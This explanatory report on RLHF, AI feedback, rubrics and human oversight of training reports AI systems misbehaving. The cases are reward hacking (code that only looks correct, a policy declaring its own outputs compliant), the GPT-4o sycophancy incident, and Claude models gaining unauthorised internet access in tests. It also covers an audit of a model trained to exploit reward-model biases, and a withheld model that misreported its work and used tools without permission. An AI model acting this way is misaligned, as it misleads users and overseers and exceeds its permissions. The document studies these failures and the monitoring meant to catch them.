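Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because the pooled dataset was four times as large by the fourth round. But reward models fitted only to the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse seen in the first round, so fresh comparisons helped even when their number stayed the same.

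The starting point for each round of policy training also mattered. Returning to the original policy every time and training it against the improved reward model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score that stayed at or below zero. Its responses had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the trained policy produced steady improvement but couldn't correct the worst runs.

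Pooling old and new comparisons may have worked better here than using only recent ones because the policy restarts from the beginning. It will write its early kinds of response again, so comparisons of them are still useful. The 2017 system discarded old comparisons, but an Atari player that has learned to return the ball won't go back to playing at random, so that system probably had less use for them.

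The policies in Asghari and colleagues' online schemes kept improving without restarts. This may be because the schemes update the reward model after every 64 choices, which gives the policy little time to exploit a mistake before new choices can correct it. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained for 6,000 steps between refits. This explanation is a guess, because the models in the two studies differ so much in size, but it fits the finding that policies are hard to repair once they have gone far wrong.

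Refitting the reward model can't remove a bias that the raters share, because each new batch of comparisons will contain it too. By each refit, the policy will also have had longer to exploit the bias.

### Fewer comparisons, fewer outputs seen

At $2 to $5 per comparison, getting the same result from 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000 cuts the cost from between $400,000 and $1 million to between $40,000 and $100,000. The original budget could instead pay for expert raters, or give each rater ten times as long to check an answer.

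It also means that raters see 40,000 responses instead of 400,000. Suppose a policy does something alarming once in 100,000 responses. If raters see a random sample, the chance that at least one of them sees it falls from 98% to 33%. Even then, a rater who is only asked to choose between two responses may not report it.

Choosing questions by uncertainty also makes the sample less random, because it directs raters to pairs on which the 100 networks disagree. As with other ensembles, the networks may share a mistake, and the algorithm would then be unlikely to select pairs that reveal it.

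Developers who use an efficient algorithm don't have to collect as few comparisons as possible. If they still collect the original 200,000, the algorithm should produce a better policy, and raters would see as many responses as before. Those responses would come from the policy at every stage of its training, whereas in the offline scheme they all come from the starting policy. Developers could also use some of the comparisons for randomly chosen pairs, including ones on which the reward model is confident. Learning would be slower, but developers might find out where that confidence is misplaced.

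## What do people still supply when AI models write the labels and the criteria?

With AI feedback, an AI model makes some or all of the comparisons that raters would otherwise make. People then write the principles the model applies, choose the examples it sees, check some of its labels, or pick the tests that a response has to pass. One such decision can change thousands of labels, while a rater's choice between two responses supplies only one.

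### Written principles

Anthropic introduced the best-known form of AI feedback, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles in ordinary English, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, criticised each answer using a principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI model chose the one that better fitted a principle drawn at random from the list. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and continued as in ordinary RLHF. Human raters still compared answers for helpfulness, while AI feedback covered harmlessness.

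A principle does the same job as the written instructions that OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors, but an AI model interprets it. Suppose a principle favours the answer that is less likely to help a criminal, and a user asks how locks work. The principle doesn't specify whether a diagram of a lock counts as help. Ten contractors might disagree about this, and the data would show their disagreement. A single AI model will probably treat most such cases alike, so if it misinterprets the principle, it will bias many labels in the same direction.

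In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which explains the reasons for much of its guidance. The company said Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

### Reward models that reason before they judge

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after reasoning about the responses, whereas a conventional reward model outputs only a score. Developers can still train a generative model on human comparisons by rewarding it when its verdict matches the rater's choice. The human feedback then covers only the verdict, not the reasoning before it.

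*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that reasoning can be trusted. Its judge lists criteria, decides which response is better on each, and then gives an overall verdict. Training that rewarded only correct overall verdicts raised the judge's accuracy on those verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. According to the researchers, this happens because the judge can pick a winner from cues such as length and then fill in the criteria to match.

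They then added two more training signals, one from reference rubrics and one from a separate model that judged each criterion without seeing the overall verdict. Accuracy rose to 65.8% on the criteria and 76.7% on the overall verdicts. The researchers measured accuracy on the criteria against people's written feedback, which another AI model had sorted into criteria, so the exact figures also depend on that model. Even so, a developer who reads a judge's explanations to check its work may be reading reasons that had little to do with the verdict.

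Generative reward models are also harder to use in reinforcement learning. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of reward model on the same comparisons. The generative one was much better at ranking responses, but most of this advantage disappeared in policy training. Training needs a numerical reward, usually the probability that the generative model gives to the verdict "A". After the model has reasoned to a conclusion, this probability is often close to 0 or 1, so a slightly better response and a far better one get nearly the same reward.

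The researchers instead had the judge compare the policy's responses with one another, and based each response's reward on how many others it beat. If there are four responses and the judge's comparisons don't contradict one another, the best response gets 3 points and the worst gets 0. Both this method and a version that requires less computation improved the trained policies, and the win rate on one chat benchmark rose from 35.8% to 41.3%. However, the reward only measures how the responses compare with one another, so the best of four bad responses still gets 3 points.

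### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the question of which response is better with a list of criteria. Take a question about a drug's side effects and a rubric with three criteria: the answer names the common side effects (weight 3), explains when to see a doctor (weight 2), and avoids jargon (weight 1). A judge marks each as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). An answer that only partly explains when to see a doctor, but meets the other two criteria, scores

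(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 6 = 0.83

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as part of its reward. A person or a model has to choose the criteria and the weights.

The formula for combining criteria can matter as much as the criteria themselves. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, divide a rubric into hard rules, which a response either meets or breaks, and principles, which it satisfies to a degree from 0 to 100:

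score = number of hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

Suppose a prompt asks for a cover letter of at most 200 words that mentions a start date, and the principles are tone and persuasiveness. A letter that meets both rules and gets 40 for tone and 60 for persuasiveness scores 2.50. A 230-word letter that mentions the start date breaks one rule and scores 1.99, even with 100 for both principles. The second part of the formula is always below 1, so higher quality can't make up for a broken rule. Liu and Wang chose to rank rules above quality, but an AI model decides which requirements in each prompt count as hard rules.

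Experts can write a good rubric for one question, but writing one for every training prompt takes a lot of time. A single general rubric for all questions takes less work but can be useless. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), scores from a general rubric written by people matched experts' preferences between research reports only 48.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

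Lv and colleagues therefore trained a model to write the rubrics. They recruited 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to compare pairs of AI-written reports. At least three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and the majority vote determined the preferred report. The model then wrote a rubric for each question, and an AI judge used it to score both reports. The model received a reward of +1 if the experts' preferred report scored higher and −1 if it didn't. It received additional reward when an AI model rated the rubric as clear and complete.

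| Source of the rubric | Agreement with the experts' choice |
|---|---|
| People, one general rubric | 48.8% |
| GPT-5, one rubric per question | 60.8% |
| Rubric writer trained on AI ratings only | 61.5% |
| Rubric writer trained on expert comparisons | 64.8% |
| Rubric writer trained on both | 65.7% |

The expert comparisons account for most of the improvement over GPT-5's rubrics. However, the test set had only about 565 pairs, so five percentage points is about 28 pairs. The difference was clearer when the team used the rubrics as rewards to train a research system. On a benchmark that AI judges score out of 100, the system scored 41.8 before training, 43.4 after training with GPT-5's rubrics, and 49.3 after training with the trained writer's rubrics.

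Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling for the rubric writer. The ceiling is probably higher, perhaps about 78%, because the majority vote of three experts is more reliable than one expert's judgment.

Human-written rubrics for individual tasks don't always do better than a model's. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a small model that learned to write rubrics from 19,000 examples produced by a larger one. Three versions of DeepSeek's language model then used the small model's rubrics to revise their answers. One version got the same overall score as it did with human-curated rubrics (0.803), and the other two scored slightly higher (by 0.022 and 0.026), although one of the three did worse on length.

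### Rewards that a program can check

With a verifiable reward, a program checks the response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. People don't compare outputs, but they still have to choose the problems and decide what the program checks. A policy trained with too few tests can learn to write programs that only look correct, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

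Programs can also check parts of a response that has no single correct answer. Weng and colleagues have a language model read each prompt and write code to check requirements such as a word limit or a required phrase. AI judges evaluate everything else. Liu and Wang's judge can run short Python programs while it evaluates a response, because language models are unreliable at tasks such as counting words. In both systems, people decide which kinds of requirement a program should check, and an AI model writes the check.

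### Human labels as a yardstick

The researchers behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* used human labels mainly to steer and test AI labels. They started with preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many of them labelled by AI models. In the first stage, they went through eight rounds like this:

1. They train a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and keep the version that best predicts the choices in a separate set of human-verified pairs.
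2. They find the human-verified pairs that this reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and pick similar pairs from the unverified pool.
3. Several language models label the new pairs. The prompt includes similar pairs that people have already labelled, and the models' answers are combined by vote.
4. The new human labels join the yardstick, and the new AI labels join the training data.

The second step retrieves eight similar pairs if the reward model gives the human choice a probability p of 50% or less. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is three when p is 73% and one when p is 95%. A few human labels can thus direct AI labelling towards the kinds of pairs the reward model judges poorly.

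The first stage produced about a million pairs. The second used no new human labels and brought the pool to 40 million. If the reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the label stayed. Otherwise language models chose the label, again with human-labelled examples in the prompt. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs as a further filter. They kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. When they reversed labels on the discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, their best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were the wrong way round.

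Adding 12 million pairs without this checking did not improve on the initial reward model. But about 290,000 of the checked pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion.

To measure what the human labels contributed, the researchers varied how they checked new pairs in the first round. The average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points when people did the checking and by 0.1 points, which could be chance, when AI models did it alone. Showing the AI models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over AI labelling without such examples.

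A second test varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a detailed protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each row used a different set of pairs, and the sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may not reflect a real improvement. People who only read two responses and chose one, as raters do in the standard account of RLHF, apparently added very little here. The value came from checking, which required annotators to search the web for factual claims and have a language model run the code, while remaining responsible for the final decision.

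These results don't show that people are inherently better labellers than AI models. None of the settings gave AI labellers the same search engines and protocol as people. The tests also covered only one of the eight rounds, since repeating the whole process for each variant would have taken too long.

### Feedback that nobody asked for

People also judge AI systems without being hired to, for instance when a user replies "that's wrong, the function still crashes". In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from such replies in a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, an AI classifier labeled 82% as having no explicit feedback, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

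The same classifier then sorted the messages into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers dropped the neutral level and kept about 186,000 responses, each with a label from 1 to 4. Their reward model estimates the chance that a response deserves more than a 1, more than a 2 and more than a 3, then adds these chances to 1 to get a score. For example, chances of 90%, 60% and 10% give a score of 2.6.

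This score has a fixed meaning, unlike one fitted to comparisons, because 1 always stands for rejection and 4 for satisfaction. Peng and colleagues found that it was much better than conventional reward models at telling liked responses from disliked ones across different conversations. The 8-billion-parameter version scored lower than the first Skywork model on RewardBench (86.0 against 93.1) but much higher on the hardest part of a test for stylistic bias (69.7 against 49.3). With the same amount of data, reward models also did better when the data came from ten times as many people.

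The users' feedback still needed correcting because some had complained when the chatbot rightly refused a request. The classifier went through the negative feedback again and found about 572 such complaints, and the researchers corrected the labels. These were only about 0.3% of the data, but the reward model preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases with the correction and 28.5% without it. The correction also made the reward model less likely to prefer the helpful answer to harmless requests, from 97.0% of the time to 72.0%, a drop that doesn't show up in the average.

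Hundreds of thousands of ordinary messages supplied most of the information, but a decision about a few hundred of them largely determined how the reward model treated refusals. The researchers decided that some dissatisfied users were wrong and used an AI model to pick out which ones.

### What developers report

The clearest recent account from a major developer is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its models. DeepSeek no longer uses conventional reward models. It uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and rubrics and a generative reward model for the rest. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning trains this one network both to write responses and to judge them.

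DeepSeek says this works better with only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". It doesn't give their number or explain who made them. The company also trained more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to match their output probabilities on its own responses. The final model minimises

w₁ · KL(π, π₁) + w₂ · KL(π, π₂) + …

where π is the final model, π₁, π₂ and so on are the specialists, and each weight w reflects how important the developers consider that specialist. A human judgement may therefore pass through a judge and a specialist before it affects the model people use. But whoever sets the weights has a direct influence on which abilities and habits come through most strongly.

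Other developers describe similar mixtures in less detail. Moonshot, another Chinese company, has combined verifiable rewards with a system in which the model assesses its own outputs against rubrics. Google said in 2025 that reinforcement learning for Gemini 2.5 focused on verifiable rewards and model-generated rewards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures under California law mention human evaluators but don't show how much of the work they do. The public record establishes that leading developers combine these methods, but not how much weight they give each one.

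### Are AI labels as good as human ones?

On some benchmarks they are. Weng and colleagues used no human preference labels at all. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt, a smaller language model marked the responses against it and gave an overall score, and programs checked the requirements that could be checked. On RewardBench 2, this reward did slightly better overall than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which had learned from human-guided labels:

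| RewardBench 2 category | Skywork, human-guided labels | Weng and colleagues, no human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 79.5 |
| Following precise instructions | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 88.1 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 92.2 |
| Staying on the subject | 98.4 | 82.7 |
| Treating equally good answers alike | 81.2 | 97.3 |
| Overall | 84.1 | 85.1 |

The two rewards have similar total scores but different strengths. Rubrics and code did better on mathematics and precise instructions, where a response either meets a requirement or doesn't. The reward model trained on human-guided labels did better on safety, facts and relevance. The AI-only reward also had an advantage because its judge was a newer and larger model, which scored 80.0 even without rubrics or code. "No human labels" applies only to this stage, since developers generally use human feedback to train models such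 as GPT-5.

AI judges did noticeably worse on research reports. When Lv and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly which of two reports was better, it agreed with the expert majority about 60% of the time. AI labels therefore seem to match human labels better when there is something definite to check than when experts have to weigh depth against clarity.

An AI judge's accuracy, like a conventional reward model's, doesn't determine how well it will train a policy. Liu and Wang found that three qualities did not always go together: how faithful a rubric is to the task, how often it picks the preferred response, and how good a policy it produces. When they trained their rubric writer further on preferences, its rubrics predicted the labels better but resembled expert rubrics less. The rival rubric-based judge with the highest preference accuracy produced a policy that declared its own responses compliant.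 That policy did worse on a test of instruction following than it had before training.

A response that claims to meet every requirement might fool a person as well as an AI judge, but an AI judge can also share the policy's mistakes. If a language model has learned the wrong date for a treaty, it may give that date in an answer and then mark the answer as correct. When the policy is its own judge, as in DeepSeek's system, it checks answers against the same learned facts it used to write them. A rater who looks up the date can catch the error, and so can a program that has the right answer, but another model from the same family may not.

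In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used only models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit, using readers' votes as the preferences. The judge matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled more stories, and smaller judges were trained on those labels. Finally, the researchers used the smaller judges to train policies to write stories and the large judge to rate the results.

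Some of the small judges reasoned before choosing, while others answered only A or B. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the human-written stories at every size. But the judges that answered directly produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, their policies' peak ratings averaged 126 points higher, on a scale like that of chess ratings. Further training could also make a judge produce a worse policy. A reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

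Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Among judges that answered directly, the largest one tested, with 14 billion parameters, was the best for training a policy with 4 billion.

The result about reasoning may partly reflect which model did the grading. The large judge answered without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the small judges that did the same. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it directly. They had another, much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, and it preferred the stories from policies trained by answer-only judges 42 times, close to an even split. That model is from the same family as the policies, and no person rated the stories.

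Reading the outputs also revealed a pattern that the ratings had not. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by an answer-only judge began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time for the same prompt cannot detect this repetition, and it may rate the line favorably every time. Someone who reads twenty stories in a row would notice it almost immediately.

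## How much oversight does this arrangement give people?

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues calls the person who compares clips a "human overseer" and presents the method as a way to make human oversight cheaper. The overseer in that system could only judge which of two short clips was better. Oversight usually means more than that. The owner of a restaurant decides what the food should be like, tastes it, recognises when a dish has gone wrong and can have the cook change it. For an AI system, the same four powers are:

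- setting the standard the system should meet
- seeing what the system does
- noticing when its behaviour departs from the standard
- correcting it

People can have one of these powers without the others. Someone who knows no tax law will notice few of the mistakes in a chatbot's answers about it, even if they read every answer.

### The argument that a reward model extends oversight

The case for using a learned reward model starts from cost, an argument that is weaker for language models than it looks. Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have people reward a system directly. But InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 responses during reinforcement learning. At a minute each, people could have judged them all in about 4,300 hours, or less than three weeks for 40 full-time contractors. OpenAI could have paid for that, though training would have had to wait for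 the contractors at every update.

After a model is released, people can't realistically review all its replies. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each user got one reply a week and a reviewer spent a minute on each, the work would take about 208,000 full-time reviewers. Reward models don't normally check those replies either, so people have to rely on the behaviour the policy learned in training.

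The next premise is that a reward model extends human judgement to outputs nobody has seen. The evidence for this is decent when the outputs resemble those raters compared, since InstructGPT's reward models predicted raters' choices about as well as one rater's choices predicted another's. Fatigue also doesn't affect a reward model's scoring, as it can a rater's.

Developers can also test a reward model, because it is a fixed program. They can have it score a thousand versions of the same answer, each with one detail changed, which is more repetition than human contractors would tolerate. When they find a fault, they can collect new comparisons and refit the model, which reduces but doesn't eliminate overoptimisation.

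If all four premises hold, people decide what counts as good behaviour in a small sample, software applies that decision everywhere, and people can still check and repair the result. The argument also assumes that people can recognise good behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling as a way to help people keep doing so on harder tasks.

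One example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgement would take people far too long, so developers could first train assistants for narrower jobs that people can judge, such as summarising the plot or checking the grammar. People would then use these assistants to help them judge novels, and those judgements would train the novelist's reward model. Systems trained this way could then help people judge even harder tasks.

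The scheme works only if judging a task is easier than doing it at every level, and if errors do not build up. If each level preserved 95% of the accuracy of the one below, five levels would preserve about 77%.

### The argument that people lose oversight

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still conclude that people have little control. They start from the fact that raters see only a sample. Suppose a policy does something harmful in 1 of every 100,000 responses, and raters compare 50,000 random pairs, which contain 100,000 responses. The chance that the fault appears at all is

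1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 = 63%

If raters recognise the fault only half the time, the chance that at least one of them notices it falls to 39%. Raters would need to compare about 150,000 pairs for the fault to have a 95% chance of appearing. At the same rate, 500 million replies a week would contain it about 5,000 times.

Even a rater who notices the fault can only choose the other response. That adds one comparison to 50,000, and the reward model may treat it as noise. Developers can do much more, but only if someone first recognises that the one odd comparison matters. In the WILDREWARD study, correcting about 572 labels out of 186,000 changed how the reward model scored refusals.

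Critics also point out that a score is a prediction, while oversight suggests a decision. A reward model scores a response without anyone having considered it, whereas a doctor who approves a prescription has considered the patient. The score predicts what raters would choose under their working conditions, perhaps in a hurry and without a search engine. Even a perfect prediction would reproduce their hasty judgement, including any tendency to accept a persuasive wrong answer.

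The last premise is that nobody can tell what standard a reward model applies by reading its weights. If a contractor's instructions include a sentence about length, anyone can find and dispute it, but a reward model's preference for length is spread over billions of parameters. Researchers can still query the model, and have found specific biases this way, such as higher scores for invented details. But they had to guess or search for each bias, and finding some doesn't show how many remain.

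In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) traced part of the difficulty to the origins of the mathematics. Reinforcement learning grew out of control theory, where an engineer trying to minimise energy use, for example, can usually work out the best behaviour and compare the system with it. No such answer exists for a model of human preferences, which also change over time. They also complained that developers and outsiders scrutinised finished language models but not the reward models used to train them. Benchmarks for open reward models have since become common, but outsiders still cannot examine a company's private reward model.

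In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sorted such difficulties into tractable and fundamental ones. The tractable ones, which better RLHF could deal with, include raters who make careless mistakes or see too little of what a system did, and the cost of evaluating reward models. The fundamental ones, which developers need something besides RLHF to solve or compensate for, include tasks too hard for people to judge, raters whom a policy can mislead, and the attempt to represent a diverse society with one reward function.

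A method can still be useful if it has a fundamental limit, but more comparisons and better reward models won't be enough to overcome that limit. The testing and refitting proposed in the favourable argument therefore address only part of the problem. The disagreement is then about whether a test would reveal the faults that matter, and whether anyone runs that test and acts on the results.

### Setting the standard

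Developers keep a lot of this power because they write the raters' instructions, choose the prompts and decide how much each reward signal counts. Leike and colleagues claimed in 2018 that, given enough feedback, reward modelling would work with any ethical outlook, user's preferences or legal framework. Lambert and colleagues quote this claim and add that whoever builds an application has to specify the ethics behind it and answer for whose preferences count. If the method can serve any standard, the company running it chooses which one to use. The raters have some influence, but most of the people affected by the result have none.

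Even the company doesn't set the standard as directly as its documents suggest. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the reward signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The mixture of rewards is therefore a second standard, which can change without any edit to the Model Spec.

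### Seeing the behaviour

Developers, as well as raters, can look at what a model does. They keep transcripts and can search them for particular kinds of behaviour.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much such a search can cover and how it can fail. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and Anthropic came across them later while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

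Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, so a random sample of 100,000 of these transcripts would have had less than a 0.1% chance of containing even one of the incidents. The search worked much better because Anthropic knew what it was looking for. Knowing what to look for also helps with ordinary faults. Suppose the harmful behaviour in the earlier example occurs only when users ask about stopping a medicine, which they do in 1 prompt out of 1,000, and that it appears in 1 out of 100 replies to those prompts. Checking about 300 of those replies would give a 95% chance of seeing it. Checking replies to random prompts would take about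 300,000 for the same chance.

People can see a great deal if they already suspect something, but they depend on AI models to do most of the reviewing, since no team could read 9.2 million transcripts. In Anthropic's case, the reviewing model came from the same family as the models under investigation.

### Noticing and correcting: ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

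The following week, OpenAI published a first account that attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a more specific explanation on 2 May. OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, one of which added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

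A calculation with made-up numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point less than a frank one, and each of three changes reduces that disadvantage by 0.4 points. If the reference policy flatters in 20% of replies and β is 0.25, the formula for the best policy gives:

| Changes in use | Flattering reply's score compared with the frank one | Flattering replies after training |
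|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.5% |
| One | −0.6 | 2% |
| Two | −0.2 | 10% |
| All three | +0.2 | 36% |

A team that tests each change separately would see flattery in 2% of replies every time. If a change also brings some benefit, the team may reasonably keep it.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and people seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

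Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to noticing the problem. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive numbers, and it launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The newsletter Interconnects expresses some sympathy for the dilemma, noting that OpenAI could check hundreds of signals before a release, that odd models are common, and that it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with one.

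The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault in the reward because it shared the fault. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which were also the source of the new reward signal, along with users' preferences between two replies and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval will produce a flattering model, which will then score better on a test of their approval.

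The incident also suggests that more human feedback doesn't necessarily mean more human oversight. The thumbs ratings came directly from users during their conversations, while the signal already in place had kept flattery down. OpenAI doesn't explain what that signal consists of, so it isn't clear how much of it came from raters. But users were reacting to single replies, and nobody had asked them whether ChatGPT should encourage a stranger's worst impulses.

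OpenAI corrected the problem faster than it detected it. It watched early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could restore that version because it still had the old model and ran ChatGPT on its own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights can't remove them from other people's computers.

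The rollback restored the old behaviour but did not fix the training process. To address that, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, let some volunteers try models earlier, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. These measures change the checks around training more than the reward. The first account also mentions revising how the company collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

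OpenAI wrote both accounts, and neither gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become. Its explanation of the cause is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without the reward signals and their weights.

### Could AI critics help raters notice more?

A critique is a model's written list of the problems in a response. A rater reads it before judging the response, which is a small-scale use of recursive reward modelling.

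In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. This help is useful, but how many flaws people still miss depends on how many they find alone. A rater who finds 30% of the flaws alone would find 45% with this much help, and would still miss most of them.

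Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger critic on code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They trained it with RLHF, partly on programs to which contractors had deliberately added bugs. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and most of those tasks didn't involve code.

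The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. When real faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose 50 responses in 1,000 contain a serious error, and a critic catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound responses. It will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a rater who trusts every alarm will be misled by about 70% of them. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer invented ones, so the people contributed mainly by rejecting bad criticisms.

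These results come from older models. Newer critics are surely better at finding bugs, but newer policies are surely also better at writing programs whose bugs are hard to find. Critiques, like answers, can persuade raters without being correct, and a critic trained on raters' approval has its own reward model, with the usual errors. Developers can test a critic by planting known flaws, as McAleese and colleagues did, though this only measures how well it finds flaws that people know how to plant.

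### Can auditors find what a model learned from its reward?

Raters judge one response or pair at a time, while an auditor investigates the whole model and can look for the reason behind a pattern in its behavior. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditing works on a model that has learned to exploit its reward model.

Researchers first trained a language model on documents describing invented biases of reward models. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had apparently learned the general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

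Comparing single outputs would be a slow way to discover this. Chocolate in a curry looks like a strange recipe and an unnecessary statistic in a history answer looks like padding, with nothing in either response to show that the two are related.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three of them had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three identified its aim. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model and read the answers, failed to identify the aim.

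With only one team in the restricted condition, the experiment can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The difference in results makes sense, though, because much of the evidence was in the data. That is also the main reason for caution, since the training data included documents that described the biases in plain English, and a search could find them. An ordinary RLHF dataset contains only choices between responses, with no description of raters' tendency to overrate length or flattery. The teams also knew they were looking for something suspicious, whereas OpenAI's testers in April 2025 had a vague impression that something was off and had to decide whether to launch.

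Still, the result counts against the strongest version of the critics' third premise. All three teams with full access inferred the model's aim, even though people couldn't read it directly off the weights. It remains unclear how well this carries over to a much more capable model with an aim that nobody planted.

### Checks outside the training signal

A developer can also refuse to release a model that training has rewarded highly. In September 2026, OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking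 permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Tests of deception helped to stop this launch, although a year and a half earlier OpenAI had said that it used such tests more to track progress than to block launches. The company had promised such a change after the GPT-4o incident, but the public accounts don't show whether that promise led to this decision. The decision also shows why a separate check is useful, because whatever mixture of rewards OpenAI used, training had produced a more capable but less honest model, and tests outside that mixture detected this.

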